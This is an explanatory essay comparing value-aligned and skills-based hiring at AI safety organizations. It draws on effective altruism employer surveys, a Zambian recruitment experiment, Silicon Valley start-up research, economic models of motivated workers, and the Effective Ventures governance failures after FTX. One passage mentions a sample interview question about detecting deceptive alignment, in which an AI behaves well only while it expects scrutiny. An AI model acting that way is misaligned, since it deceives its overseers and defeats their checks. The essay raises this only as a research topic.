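# Value-aligned hiring versus professional hiring in AI safety organizations

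## What the two ways of hiring are, and the case for each

AI safety organizations are the research groups, company teams, policy institutes and funders that work to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them practise value-aligned hiring, which means they prefer candidates who share the organization's aims and, in the stronger form, the outlook of the effective altruism movement. In professional hiring, an employer chooses candidates for their demonstrated skill, credentials and experience, without requiring particular beliefs. Most employers mix the two. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, says in its 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it evaluates researchers "primarily through work tests". It also explains why it thinks the work matters to civilization, which mildly encourages people who agree to apply.

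### Effective altruism and its employers

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community whose members try to do the most good they can with limited resources. *Centre for Effective Altruism*, by the EA careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, describes the approach as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, then acting on the answer. Members therefore put a good deal of effort into comparing problems by how large they are, how few people work on them, and how much progress more work would bring. Many also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On that view, a catastrophe that ended humanity would be worse than almost anything else, so the risk from advanced AI became one of their highest priorities.

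Several early AI safety groups grew up inside this community. When 80,000 Hours set out in 2017 to survey every organization with full-time staff whose founders identified strongly with EA, its list included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, AI Impacts, and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. There was little reason to recruit elsewhere, since hardly anybody outside the movement and its neighbours was worrying about the distant future at all. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team described the shortage directly: money was plentiful, and the constraint was the small number of people with "the motivation, context, and skills" to use it. (Context, here and below, means knowledge of the field, its people and its arguments.)

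80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports on a survey of 16 organizations in August 2016, when these employers were forming their hiring habits. Respondents often said they put a lot of emphasis on hiring people already involved in EA, but they also complained about the resulting hires. One asked for "competent (experienced!) generalists, as opposed to competent, young up-and-comers".

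A year later, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) quantified the trade-off. Leaders estimated that doubling their quality-adjusted pool of applicants would let them do 49% more good, compared with 28% for doubling their funding (both averages weighted by organization size). One respondent guessed that raising salaries by 50% would win over only one extra candidate in ten while adding 30% to total costs, because existing staff would need the rise too. Another thought higher pay would hardly help, since the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic.

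The third survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), found little demand for more people extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism. Of 37 respondents, five said their organization would need more of them, while 20 said it would need more operations staff and 20 more managers. Nobody listed enthusiasts as a need of the community as a whole. The factors that most often decided hiring were general mental ability, good judgement, and fit with the team apart from EA values. 80,000 Hours attributed the low scores for enthusiasm to supply, because the community already had plenty of enthusiasts. Employers can't use a trait that nearly every applicant has to choose between applicants, however much they care about it. The survey therefore shows which traits were scarce among likely applicants, but rather little about how much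 value alignment was worth.

The leaders' own opinions had largely converged. When asked which of four charitable funds did the most good per dollar, 18 of 28 chose the one for the long-term future and one chose global development. By contrast, in a 2017 survey of 1,450 community members, 41% named poverty reduction as their top priority. The leaders may have been better informed. 80,000 Hours also raised the possibility that leaders were wrongly inclined to hire people who agreed with them, and its data can't distinguish between the two explanations. In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and forum, put similar questions to 33 leaders and senior staff. Their answers about the community's most pressing problem included "Groupthink" and the appearance of insularity.

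### Three things a values screen may test

A screen is any step in hiring that removes candidates, and a values screen may test for different things. The weakest requirement is mission alignment, which means the candidate cares about the organization's own goal, for whatever reason. A stronger requirement is that the candidate accepts EA's wider views, such as longtermism or the duty to do the most good. A values screen may also test for familiarity with the EA community, meaning its events, books, forums and people. A person can have that familiarity without holding any of EA's views.

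Google DeepMind's safety team hires for mission alignment. In a 2026 advertisement, the team describes its members as "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon", that it may pose existential risks, and that they have a responsibility to act. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Candidates don't have to be effective altruists, but they do have to share a forecast as well as a motive, so an engineer who cared about safety but expected AGI in fifty years might struggle. The team finds mission alignment hard to judge from a CV, so it asks for a note with one paragraph on why the candidate would fit and one on why they want to join. It asks applicants who haven't worked on extreme risks before to explain why they want to switch.

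BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers do not insist on years of experience in the field. They look for people who can explain in their own words why the work matters and who, ideally, have made a career choice that reflects that belief.

For a job growing the longtermist fields, Open Philanthropy wanted people "deeply familiar with, and interested in, effective altruism and longtermism". The same advertisement said that it relied more on work tests and interviews than on credentials, so an employer can combine a strong preference for shared values with a skills-first process. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and its wording has changed for at least some posts. The criteria in its advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer,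 Technical AI Safety*, which closed in November 2025, mention neither effective altruism nor longtermism. They include well-thought-out views on catastrophic risk from AI and on the case for and against particular lines of research. The organization still wants staff who share its "passion for accomplishing as much good as we can", which is the central idea of effective altruism.

CEA uses a checklist to test candidates' familiarity with effective altruism. Its application form let them tick any of eleven activities, including attending an EA Global conference, reading one of three books, leading a local group, and regularly reading the movement's online forum. Impact Ops, a firm that recruits for AI safety nonprofits, says in its June 2026 advertisement *Senior Recruitment Specialist* that a candidate will "likely have" a network within AI safety, effective altruism or LessWrong (a forum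 popular with both groups). The firm describes the talent pool as thin and relationship-driven, so a network is arguably part of a recruiter's job.

Context is easy to confuse with value alignment. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* includes a sample question about designing an evaluation to detect deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only while it expects scrutiny. Answering well takes knowledge, which a cynic could have. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) described having context without alignment in a job outside AI. The commenter understood the product and knew everyone involved, but thought the product "not that great" and would probably leave for a better offer.

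### The case for alignment

Much of the work in these organizations is hard to check. Suppose an analyst spends three months on a report, then notices a consideration that makes it worthless. If the analyst keeps quiet, a manager who hasn't done the same reading won't know. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the person doing the work has information and interests that the person paying for it does not share. Employers normally deal with it through supervision and incentives, but research judgement is hard to supervise, and management time was already short (leaders named it among their most common constraints in 2019). An employee who wants the right answer for its own sake needs less supervision. This may also be true outside research. A commenter on 80,000 Hours (2018), in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, suspected that people overlook this advantage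 of aligned operations staff, whose tacit knowledge of the mission and the community lets them work more independently. Part of that benefit comes from knowledge that a capable outsider could learn.

The argument is even stronger when the job is to decide what is worth doing. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grantmakers in late 2025 and expected to give out more than $130 million that year, over $40 million for each of them. It relies heavily on their own opinions about whole research agendas, and there is no clear measure of success that could be used to correct a grantmaker who is subtly pursuing something else. 80,000 Hours made a related argument in 2018, saying that some EA organizations take unconventional moral positions, so they "can't count on common-sense" to keep a new colleague aligned with them and end up turning away people who look suitable on paper.

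Another worry about hiring outsiders is drift. Each hire who finds the founding ideas a bit odd may pull the organization slightly toward what the surrounding profession already does, without any single hire being to blame. One reader of *Hiring non-EA Talent*, an essay by a community builder who had worked in China and Serbia, called this the main drawback of outside recruitment. The same reader added that someone hired for a role where values hardly matter may later apply for one where they do, and that passing them over for a less qualified person who shares the organization's values is likely to cause conflict. These arguments assume that the founders were right. If they were wrong, a pull toward the mainstream would be an improvement, and another reader of the essay wanted "normal people around to provide sanity checks".

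One argument for value-aligned hiring is that safety organizations pay poorly, but this is no longer true of all of them. BlueDot describes the typical employer as an organization of under 50 people that cannot match the salaries of big technology companies and so looks for motives beyond money. A reader of the hiring essay worried about outsiders who accept less than the market rate at an organization nobody has heard of. Believers in the mission have an innocent reason to do so, but others may be applying because no better employer would hire them. METR's *Careers*, however, now lists base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and Coefficient Giving advertised starting pay of about $126,000 to $287,000. Good pay removes the worry about weak candidates, but it also removes a crude screen for values, since low salaries deterred people who cared only about money. An employer that pays well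 may therefore have more reason to ask about motives than it had before.

### The case for hiring on skill and record

The simplest argument for professional hiring is that some jobs take years to learn. Early employers drew on a young community that was strong in philosophy, software and economics. *Hiring non-EA Talent* says this community lacked experienced managers, recruiters, and people who understood immigration rules and legal compliance. An accountant's mission alignment makes no difference to the tax office. EA Serbia, the author's own group, hired two part-time staff from the charity world who knew nothing of EA, put them through an introductory course in their first month, and credited them with a huge improvement in its outreach. A reader reported similar success with a professional event manager. These anecdotes come from people who chose to share good experiences, and they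 concern jobs whose results are easy to check, such as whether an event took place.

Experienced people are still scarce. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that employers had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found a lack of senior researchers able to supervise juniors. Several of Barnes's respondents also said that, outside technical research, a short course or fellowship could give a talented person enough context to be hired. If so, an outsider can learn about the field faster than someone new to work can gain experience, although Barnes reports that policy posts need only one to three years of it.

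A second complaint is that values screens reward the appearance of caring. Employers can't directly observe whether candidates care, so they judge by vocabulary, acquaintances and attendance at events. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, spent about six months volunteering for two AI safety groups, taking courses and going to events. Advisers told her that the field needed her skills and that she should work on being visible and "signalling [her] alignment". By June 2026 she had promising leads but no contract. A commenter on her account wondered whether such a system selects people who can afford a long stretch of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. A comment on *AI safety is maturing*, a write-up of 2026 interviews with hiring managers, listed the demand for full mission alignment among the reasons good people stay away.

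Personal networks make this worse. The organizers of *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a 2026 panel on work outside research, told prospective applicants that "referrals and ecosystem fluency do most of the work". Managers have sensible reasons to rely on people they know. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, by a hiring manager in EA for over ten years, recommends informal references from people who have worked with both the manager and the candidate, because the manager knows how freely those people give praise. Ben West, another hiring manager, told Marais's readers that he could ask trusted contacts for "highly skilled" people and get the kind of people he meant, but that he would then never hire from outside his circle. Neither manager is testing for belief, but the effect on outsiders is about the same as if they were.

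AK. and West had earlier tested whether CEA's checklist was useful, analysing 492 applications for eight posts in *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?* (2022). Each extra activity a candidate ticked was associated with about 1.2 times the odds of passing the screening interview, and having attended a conference or retreat with 2.5 times the odds of passing the first sift. But after controlling for their other answers, candidates who said they had chosen a job or degree on EA principles had less than half the odds of passing the interview. West guessed that newcomers tick that box freely while committed members hold themselves to a stricter standard. AK. and West concluded that managers should not filter strongly on reported engagement.

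However, their outcome measure was how far candidates got in CEA's own hiring process, and nobody measured how well the successful candidates later worked. The answers may also have influenced the managers who screened the candidates. CEA exists to serve the EA community, so a weak result there suggests an even weaker one at an organization that studies neural networks.

Conventional credentials did no better. In a later analysis of 85 applicants for one software engineering post, CEA found that traditional qualifications were almost uncorrelated with getting an offer. This was only one post, and again an offer is not a measure of job performance, but the result suggests that the strongest alternative to screening for values is a good work test, and that a CV is much less useful.

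### What a values screen costs: an illustration

Both sides agree that screening candidates for their values shrinks the hiring pool. A hypothetical example shows the few quantities that determine how much this matters.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one post, and their scores on a skill test follow a normal distribution. The best applicant has an expected score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the employer first applies a values screen that 5% pass, the best of the remaining 50 has an expected score about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is one standard deviation lower than without the screen.

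Tests of skill predict performance imperfectly, however. If the test correlates 0.5 with performance on the job, a candidate who scores 3.2 is expected to perform only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and one who scores 2.2 is expected to perform 1.1 above it. The loss therefore halves, to about 0.5 standard deviations, which is the difference between an average applicant and one better than 69% of the applicants. Alignment is worth prioritizing if, in this post, it adds more than that to what the person achieves. An effect that large is hard to believe for someone who runs payroll, but it seems modest for a grantmaker who steers $40 million a year with nobody able to check the reasoning.

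The example assumes that skill and values are independent, so the 50 who pass are as skilled on average as the rest. The employer gives up less skill by screening if the committed applicants are more skilled than average, and more if the culture puts off the most skilled people. The example also assumes one vacancy. With ten posts to fill from the same pool, the employer has to go further down the short list, and the average gap in measured skill grows to about 1.3.

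The strictness of the screen matters most. If half the applicants pass, which seems possible for a plain question about why they want the job, the best of 500 still scores about 3.0, and the expected loss in performance is a tenth of a standard deviation. A test of mission alignment may therefore reduce expected performance very little, while requiring EA's whole outlook, or three years of attending conferences, reduces it a great deal. An employer can also limit the loss by giving alignment some weight in the final decision instead of making it a requirement.

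### Where the candidate would otherwise go

A stranger argument for hiring outsiders comes from effective altruism's own focus on counterfactual impact, the difference a hire makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. A person who cares deeply about doing good will probably do some good even if they aren't hired. Suppose a committed candidate would do 10 units of good in the job and 7 elsewhere, so hiring her adds 3. A professional who is indifferent to the cause would do 6 in the job and 1 elsewhere, so hiring him adds 5. By this measure, the employer should hire the professional, even though he would do less good in the job. A reader of *Hiring non-EA Talent* made a milder version of the argument, that hiring an outsider for a routine job frees a committed person for something more valuable.

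The arithmetic is correct, but the 7 is doubtful because it assumes that a committed candidate who is rejected will find other work nearly as useful. Applicants often don't. Marais supported herself with commercial web design while she waited. In 2018, 80,000 Hours estimated that the organizations it surveyed had hired only 30 to 50 people in total over the previous year, and commenters objected that these employers lacked the capacity to absorb talent more than they lacked talent. If the rejected candidate returns to web design, her 7 falls to perhaps 1, hiring her adds 9, and the argument reverses. The argument works best for people with several good offers inside the field. It also requires an employer to count good done at other organizations as its own, which a manager with a deadline may be slow to do.

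### The claims that the cases test

Most of this disagreement is about what recruits do once they have the job, which surveys of employers cannot settle. The cases that follow bear on three claims. Supporters of value-aligned hiring say that recruits who lack a prioritization framework, an explicit method for ranking problems by how much good extra work on them would do, drift toward easy or fashionable problems. They also say that these recruits give way sooner when money or career interests conflict with the mission. Critics make the third claim, that screening for shared values made the field insular. Some people inside effective altruism make a sharper version of this criticism, saying that the phrase "value-aligned" hides an orthodoxy.

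## Evidence from other employers: health workers in Zambia and Silicon Valley start-ups

Like AI safety organizations, other employers fear that ambitious recruits will care less about the mission. The best test of that fear took place in rural Zambia. In 2010 the government created a civil-service post, the community health assistant, and set out to place two in each of 167 communities. Until then, churches and charities had provided much of the community health care through informal health workers, many of them volunteers. The new job offered a route to becoming a nurse or a clinical officer, and officials worried about who this would attract. The health ministry's director of human resources wondered whether people who saw themselves as civil servants would still "be connected to the community".

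### Two posters for one job

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this worry in a field experiment. They randomly assigned half of 48 districts to a poster about careers and the other half to one about service. The career poster included the line "Become a community health worker to gain skills and boost your career!" and listed the higher posts a recruit could reach. The service poster began "Want to serve your community?" and described the chance to protect the health of family and neighbours. The posters had the same layout and entry requirements, and neither mentioned pay, which the government had not yet set.

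Recruits from all districts then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion. Both groups therefore had the same incentives when they started work, so any difference in performance should reflect who had applied. To check that the incentives were the same, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that named benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from career districts put 16% of their beans on a good future career, and recruits from service districts put 12%. Nearly two years later, the shares were 16% and 15%. Both groups put the most beans on serving the community both times, although they may have guessed which answer sounded best.

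The drive brought in 2,457 applications, and 1,585 eligible candidates came to interview. To measure prosociality (roughly, how much candidates cared about the community's welfare), the researchers asked candidates whether they saw themselves still living in the community in five to ten years. They also showed candidates pictures of two circles, labelled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees, and asked them to choose one picture.

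| | Career districts | Service districts |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed candidates: exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Interviewed candidates: aiming for a higher-ranked post | 25% | 19% |
| Interviewed candidates: prosociality score | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Panels' choices: exam score | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Panels' choices: aiming for a higher-ranked post | 36% | 25% |
| Panels' choices: prosociality score | 2.55 | 2.55 |

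The career poster attracted candidates with better exam results and more ambition. They also scored slightly lower on prosociality, as officials had feared, though the difference could easily be due to chance. There was no difference in prosociality among the candidates the panels chose.

In August 2012, 307 graduates of the course started work. Their main task was to visit households, and they sent the ministry a text message about each visit. Over 18 months, recruits from service districts averaged 319 visits, and recruits from career districts averaged 94 more, or 29%. Both groups reported working similar hours, and their visits lasted equally long. About two-thirds of the extra visits were return visits to the same households, which the ministry wanted. The career recruits also organized nearly twice as many community meetings.

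Workers keen to impress might have sent more messages without making more visits, so the researchers also looked at clinic records and surveyed 738 households with young children. Births at health centres rose by 30% in career districts relative to service districts, and polio vaccinations of infants rose by 20%. About 16% of the children in career districts were underweight, compared with 21% in service districts. This estimate is less certain than the visit counts, because chance alone would produce a gap that large between 6% and 11% of the time, depending on the statistical test. But career districts also did better on severe underweight, immunization and breastfeeding.

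The experiment also bears on the claim that career-minded recruits leave sooner. They didn't, at least at first, as about 82% of both groups were still reporting visits after their compulsory first year. However, the ministry made health workers wait two years before applying for higher posts, so an 18-month study could hardly have recorded departures for promotion. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for further professional training, and three had won places and study leave. That is a small number, but it excludes people who left for other reasons.

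One rival explanation is that recruits from service districts worked less hard because they were disappointed to discover that they had joined a career ladder. Ashraf and colleagues think this is unlikely, though they can't rule it out entirely. Only 4% of those recruits dropped out during training, and the gap in visits stayed about the same in each six-month period, whereas disappointment should fade over time.

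### Why the selection panels mattered

Each five-member panel consisted of a district health official, someone from the local health centre, and three people from the neighbourhood health committee. A candidate who didn't stand out in any way had a 9% chance of being nominated. Being among the top three in exam results added 15 to 19 percentage points, ambition for a higher post added 6 to 11, and being among the top three in prosociality added 3 to 7. The panels therefore selected mainly on skill and gave some weight to commitment. Their criteria were much the same in both sets of districts.

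To see how much the panels' choices mattered, the researchers simulated panels that picked candidates at random. Random panels would typically have hired people with a prosociality score of 2.46 in career districts and 2.54 in service districts. The people the real panels chose scored 2.55 in both. The career poster had made the applicant pool slightly less prosocial, but mainly among candidates whom panels were unlikely to pick.

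Ashraf and colleagues explain the strong commitment of the ablest applicants by what able people give up to take such a job. Suppose the job pays 5, and a person's commitment adds between 0 and 5 to what the job is worth to them. Someone of middling ability who could earn 6 elsewhere applies if her commitment adds more than 1. An abler person who could earn 9 applies only if it adds more than 4. The ablest, who could earn 11, never applies, because the job is worth at most 10 to her.

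If the job also offers promotion prospects worth 2, the middling candidate applies however little she cares, so that part of the pool becomes less committed. But the most able candidate now applies too, if her commitment is above 4. An employer who picks from the top of the pool gets somebody with a commitment above 4 either way, and a more capable person when the job offers promotion.

This reasoning depends on three conditions, which AI safety employers meet unevenly. First, applicants must know that the work does social good, which is easy enough to arrange. Second, selectors must be able to recognize ability. Zambian panels could look at school exam results, but research judgement is much harder to assess in advance, and a panel that guesses badly gets results closer to those of the random draw. (Even then, the loss of commitment in Zambia would have been small.) Third, talented people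 must be able to earn more elsewhere. A nonprofit that pays modestly meets this condition, but an employer that matches the salaries of leading AI companies may not, because in the example above a job paying 11 would attract the ablest candidate even if she had no commitment.

Earlier experiments on pay had mixed results. As Ashraf and colleagues report, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found in 2013 that higher salaries for civil-service jobs attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as public-spirited. Deserranno found in 2019 that expecting higher earnings discouraged prosocial candidates from applying for a charity job that combined sales with health promotion. The job was already partly commercial, so applicants may have inferred something about what kind of employer the charity was from the promise of money. An AI company recruiting for its safety team could face the same problem.

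The Zambian experiment compared more talented recruits with less talented ones who cared about the community to the same degree, so it doesn't show that commitment is unimportant. The result supports advertising a mission-driven job as a good career and then selecting strictly on ability, but it gives no reason to ignore values at the interview.

The health workers also didn't choose their own problems. The ministry told them to visit households, and the visits were easy to count. AI safety researchers often choose what to work on, so the experiment can't test whether recruits without a prioritization framework drift toward easy or fashionable work.

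Just over half of the people eligible for the Zambian job were out of work or in unpaid work, so hiring them took little from other employers. A talented engineer who joins a safety group, by contrast, may be leaving a job where she was already useful.

Perhaps the most widely applicable finding is that screening applicants on measured traits can miss much of what affects their performance. The measured traits that best predicted visits accounted for only 44% of the gap between the groups, and the rest came from qualities that nobody had measured. An employer using the service poster could not have hired the same staff by demanding higher exam scores, because the people it wanted had not applied.

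### Hiring for fit in Silicon Valley

All the Zambian recruits joined one employer with one set of rules. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, led by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, compared organizations that hired in different ways. It followed Silicon Valley technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees until June 2001. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) analysed the 156 firms for which it had interviews about the founder's intentions.

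Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organizational model in mind. The researchers coded the answers on three points: what would attach people to the firm, how the firm would choose them, and what would keep their work on course. Five combinations stood out.

| Founder's model | Attachment | Selection | Control | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task at hand | Peers and culture | 49 |
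| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Commitment | Sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task at hand | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task at hand | Direct oversight | 5 |
| Other combinations | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 |

The commitment firms beat the star and engineering firms on two of the three outcomes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* pointed out that one might expect the star and engineering models to do best in an industry so dependent on technical talent. Of the 154 firms in the failure analysis, 28 failed, and none of those had a founder with the commitment model. At any given time, a private firm founded on commitment was also about three times as likely to go public as an otherwise similar engineering firm.

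After they went public, star firms grew in market value about 6% a month faster than comparable engineering firms. Commitment firms grew about 2% slower than the engineering firms, a difference small enough to be chance. One possible explanation is that a close-knit staff helps a young firm survive, while exceptional people help it grow once it has succeeded.

These groups are small. If the 28 failures had fallen at random among the 154 firms, all eleven commitment firms would still have survived about one time in ten, so their perfect record is suggestive but could be due to chance. The growth figures rest on the 42 firms that went public during the study, and only a handful of those can have been star firms.

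The study also didn't randomly assign founders to their models, so it can show that two things went together and which came first, but not that the same founders would have failed more often had they hired for skill. Founders who talk about belonging may also be more patient or better at raising money. Hannan and colleagues adjusted for industry, revenue, venture capital and market conditions, which removes some of these explanations but not the ones they couldn't measure. Their sample also excluded firms that had failed before the project found them or had never reached ten employees. If hiring for fit causes some firms to fail in their first year, say because the founders recruit only their friends, the project would have missed it.

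It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from hiring. Founders with the commitment model combined selection on fit with a sense of belonging and control by colleagues, and the three may work only together. Burton and O'Reilly (2004), in *Walking the talk*, separated the values that leaders of high-technology start-ups professed from the employment practices they used. Both were associated with more flotations and fewer failures, and each tended to strengthen the benefit of the other. An organization that asks applicants about its values but then treats them as any other employer would may be getting only part of the effect.

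Cultural fit in these firms meant how well a recruit would connect with other employees. This differs considerably from sharing a view about the future of humanity, although Anthropic's culture interview also selects for fit. The measures of success also apply poorly to research nonprofits. A start-up that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, but a nonprofit can survive for years on the goodwill of a few donors, so a low failure rate among nonprofits would be weaker evidence that their hiring had worked.

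The project's strongest result is that firms that changed their founding model did worse. Firms whose chief executive held a different model from the founder's failed at about three times the rate of firms that had changed neither their model nor their leadership. Appointing an outside chief executive made no clear difference by itself. Among firms that went public, those that changed their model grew in market value about 5% a month more slowly, which compounds to nearly a sixfold gap over three years. The change alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap, and some of these firms may have abandoned their founding model because they were already in trouble.

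Still, the pattern should worry a safety organization that began with a circle of like-minded friends and now wants to hire professionals. Hannan and colleagues found no particular change of model that reliably helped across the outcomes they studied, though they had too few firms to rule one out. They attribute the pattern to staff forming expectations about what binds them to an employer and resenting it when the terms change. If so, a founder who expects to need professional managers later would do better to hire on skill from the start, or at least to say early on that the organization will do so later.

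### Why motivation might matter more than bonuses

To explain why commitment should help, Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled an employer who hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses his effort, *e*, which equals the probability of success. Effort lowers his payoff by *e*²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. She can offer a bonus, *b*, for success, but she can't fine him for failure.

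Success is worth *π* to the employer. It also gives a worker who shares the mission a private satisfaction, *θ*, which is zero for a worker who doesn't care about the mission.

1. The worker weighs his expected reward, *e*(*b* + *θ*), against the cost of effort. His best choice is *e* = *b* + *θ*, so satisfaction motivates him exactly as much as an equal amount of money.
2. The employer, who knows this, chooses the bonus that maximizes her expected gain, (*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*). As long as she values success more than he does, the answer is *b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2, which makes his effort (*π* + *θ*)/2.

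Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. An indifferent worker gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker with a *θ* of 0.2 gets a smaller bonus of 0.2 but succeeds 40% of the time. Before paying the basic wage, the employer expects to gain 0.09 from the first worker and 0.16 from the second.

The result changes when the worker has good outside offers. The employer then has to raise the bonus to keep him, and in the model his effort depends only on how good those offers are. A motivated worker accepts a lower bonus than an indifferent one but works no harder. For a safety group competing with AI companies for the same engineers, the main effect of shared values might therefore be lower salaries.

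The model also assumes that everyone can tell whether the project succeeded. In much AI safety research nobody will know for years, so the employer has no result to reward. With no bonus, effort equals *θ*, so the motivated worker in the example still tries and the indifferent one does nothing. The model exaggerates this difference, because real people also work out of professional pride or fear of dismissal, but it still strengthens the case for value-aligned hiring in work that is hard to check.

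Two further assumptions in Besley and Ghatak's model make that case look stronger. The employer observes each worker's motivation perfectly, whereas real candidates can learn what to say. The worker also has a single project and chooses only how hard to work on it, so he can't work devotedly on the wrong thing, which is the failure that supporters of prioritization frameworks worry about most.

Workers in the model get full satisfaction only from an employer whose mission matches theirs, so general goodwill is not enough. Someone who wants to reduce discrimination by today's algorithms may be less motivated at a group that works to prevent human extinction than at a civil-rights charity. This is a reason to ask candidates whether they care about the organization's own goal, but not whether they agree with the rest of effective altruism, except where those views affect what the organization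 does.

A well-matched staff can make it harder for an employer to change strategy. In the model, the employer gains from a change only if it raises *π* + *θ*, the combined value of success to her and to the worker. Suppose a new strategy would raise the value to her from 0.6 to 0.7, but the worker finds it uninspiring and his satisfaction drops from 0.2 to 0.05. The total falls from 0.8 to 0.75, so she is better off keeping the old strategy. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation. A safety group whose researchers joined out of love for one line of work could have the same difficulty changing direction when the evidence begins to favour another.

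### What a group that agrees fails to find out

A values screen selects for similar beliefs as well as motivation. Van den Steen (2010), in *Culture Clash*, developed a theory of how shared beliefs and values affect a firm. A manager who expects an employee to make the same choices she would has less reason to monitor him and more reason to let him decide. People also coordinate faster, work harder to carry out decisions, and spend less time trying to influence one another, but they experiment less and collect less information.

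Suppose, for example, that a manager and an analyst must choose between research plans A and B, and a month-long pilot would reveal which is better. If both are 90% sure of A, each sees only a 10% chance that the pilot would change their choice, so they will probably skip it. If the analyst is instead 90% sure of B, each expects the pilot to persuade the other, so both have a reason to run it. The pilot delays them by a month and may cause friction, but if A is the wrong plan, they find out before committing to it, unlike the pair who agreed.

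The mistake often does a start-up little harm, because customers soon complain. A safety organization may wait years to learn whether its work succeeded, so almost all its information has to come from tests and arguments that somebody deliberately pursues. Slow feedback therefore makes the loss of information more harmful, but it also makes shared beliefs more useful as a substitute for supervision. Because the difficulty of measuring AI safety work strengthens the case for both kinds of hiring, an employer can't choose between them on that basis alone.

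Employers can avoid some of the conflict by separating goals from beliefs about how to reach them. Two researchers can both want to prevent a catastrophe and disagree about whether advanced AI will arrive in five years or thirty. Screening for the goal keeps most of the motivation in Besley and Ghatak's model and still allows disagreement. Google DeepMind's safety team screens for both the goal and a forecast. Coefficient Giving's interest in arguments for and against research agendas leaves more room for dissent, provided that graders can reward a good argument they disagree with. One drawback of the separation is that a manager who trusts an analyst's motives but doubts his judgement will still want to check his work.

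Even a group that contains dissenters may not hear from them. In their draft paper *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) analysed how shared beliefs and preferences give rise to social norms, and why people may enforce norms they privately disagree with. The norms can then drift away from what members think. Li and Van den Steen expect this more in attractive organizations, where people presumably have more to lose by not belonging. A researcher who has come to doubt that AI will advance quickly might still correct a new colleague for voicing the same doubt, because colleagues expect agreement from someone who belongs. Outsiders, and perhaps the director, would be unable to tell an office full of such people from one full of believers.

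## Operations and management posts: Effective Ventures and the 2026 interviews

The case for professional hiring should be easiest to make in accounting, law and management, since people outside effective altruism have decades of experience in them. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many of the movement's projects, did not have enough of that experience and later had to answer to a regulator for its weak controls.

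Effective Ventures began in 2011 as a home for two young projects, 80,000 Hours and the donation group Giving What We Can. It grew into a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to other projects and handles some of their administration. By November 2022 it consisted of two linked charities, one British and one American, with about a dozen projects between them, including CEA, BlueDot and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The projects' combined budgets exceeded $100 million. Zachary Robinson, who later ran the American charity, recounts in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that neither charity then had a chief executive. The boards made the decisions themselves, and one in-house lawyer, who had joined that July, covered every project in Britain.

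### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had donated to the charities, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Two trustees of the British charity also had roles in FTX's philanthropy, one as chief executive of its foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser. Some projects had already spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. The two charities eventually gave the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, which, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, equalled everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Mintz, a law firm the charities hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone at either charity had known about the fraud.

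The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, concluded in *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the British trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse. But it found that before the collapse the charity had not followed its financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew, and that it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. New trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. Even so, the Commission found no sign that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

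Most of these problems could have happened to any young organization that grew too fast, so they can't all be blamed on value-aligned hiring. Better administrators would not have caught the fraud. Robinson thinks catching it would have required at least an expert audit of FTX's finances, which a charity has no power to demand. Experienced staff would more plausibly have stopped projects from spending money that hadn't arrived. They might also have written the missing policies in quieter years, so that the charities didn't have to buy legal advice at emergency prices.

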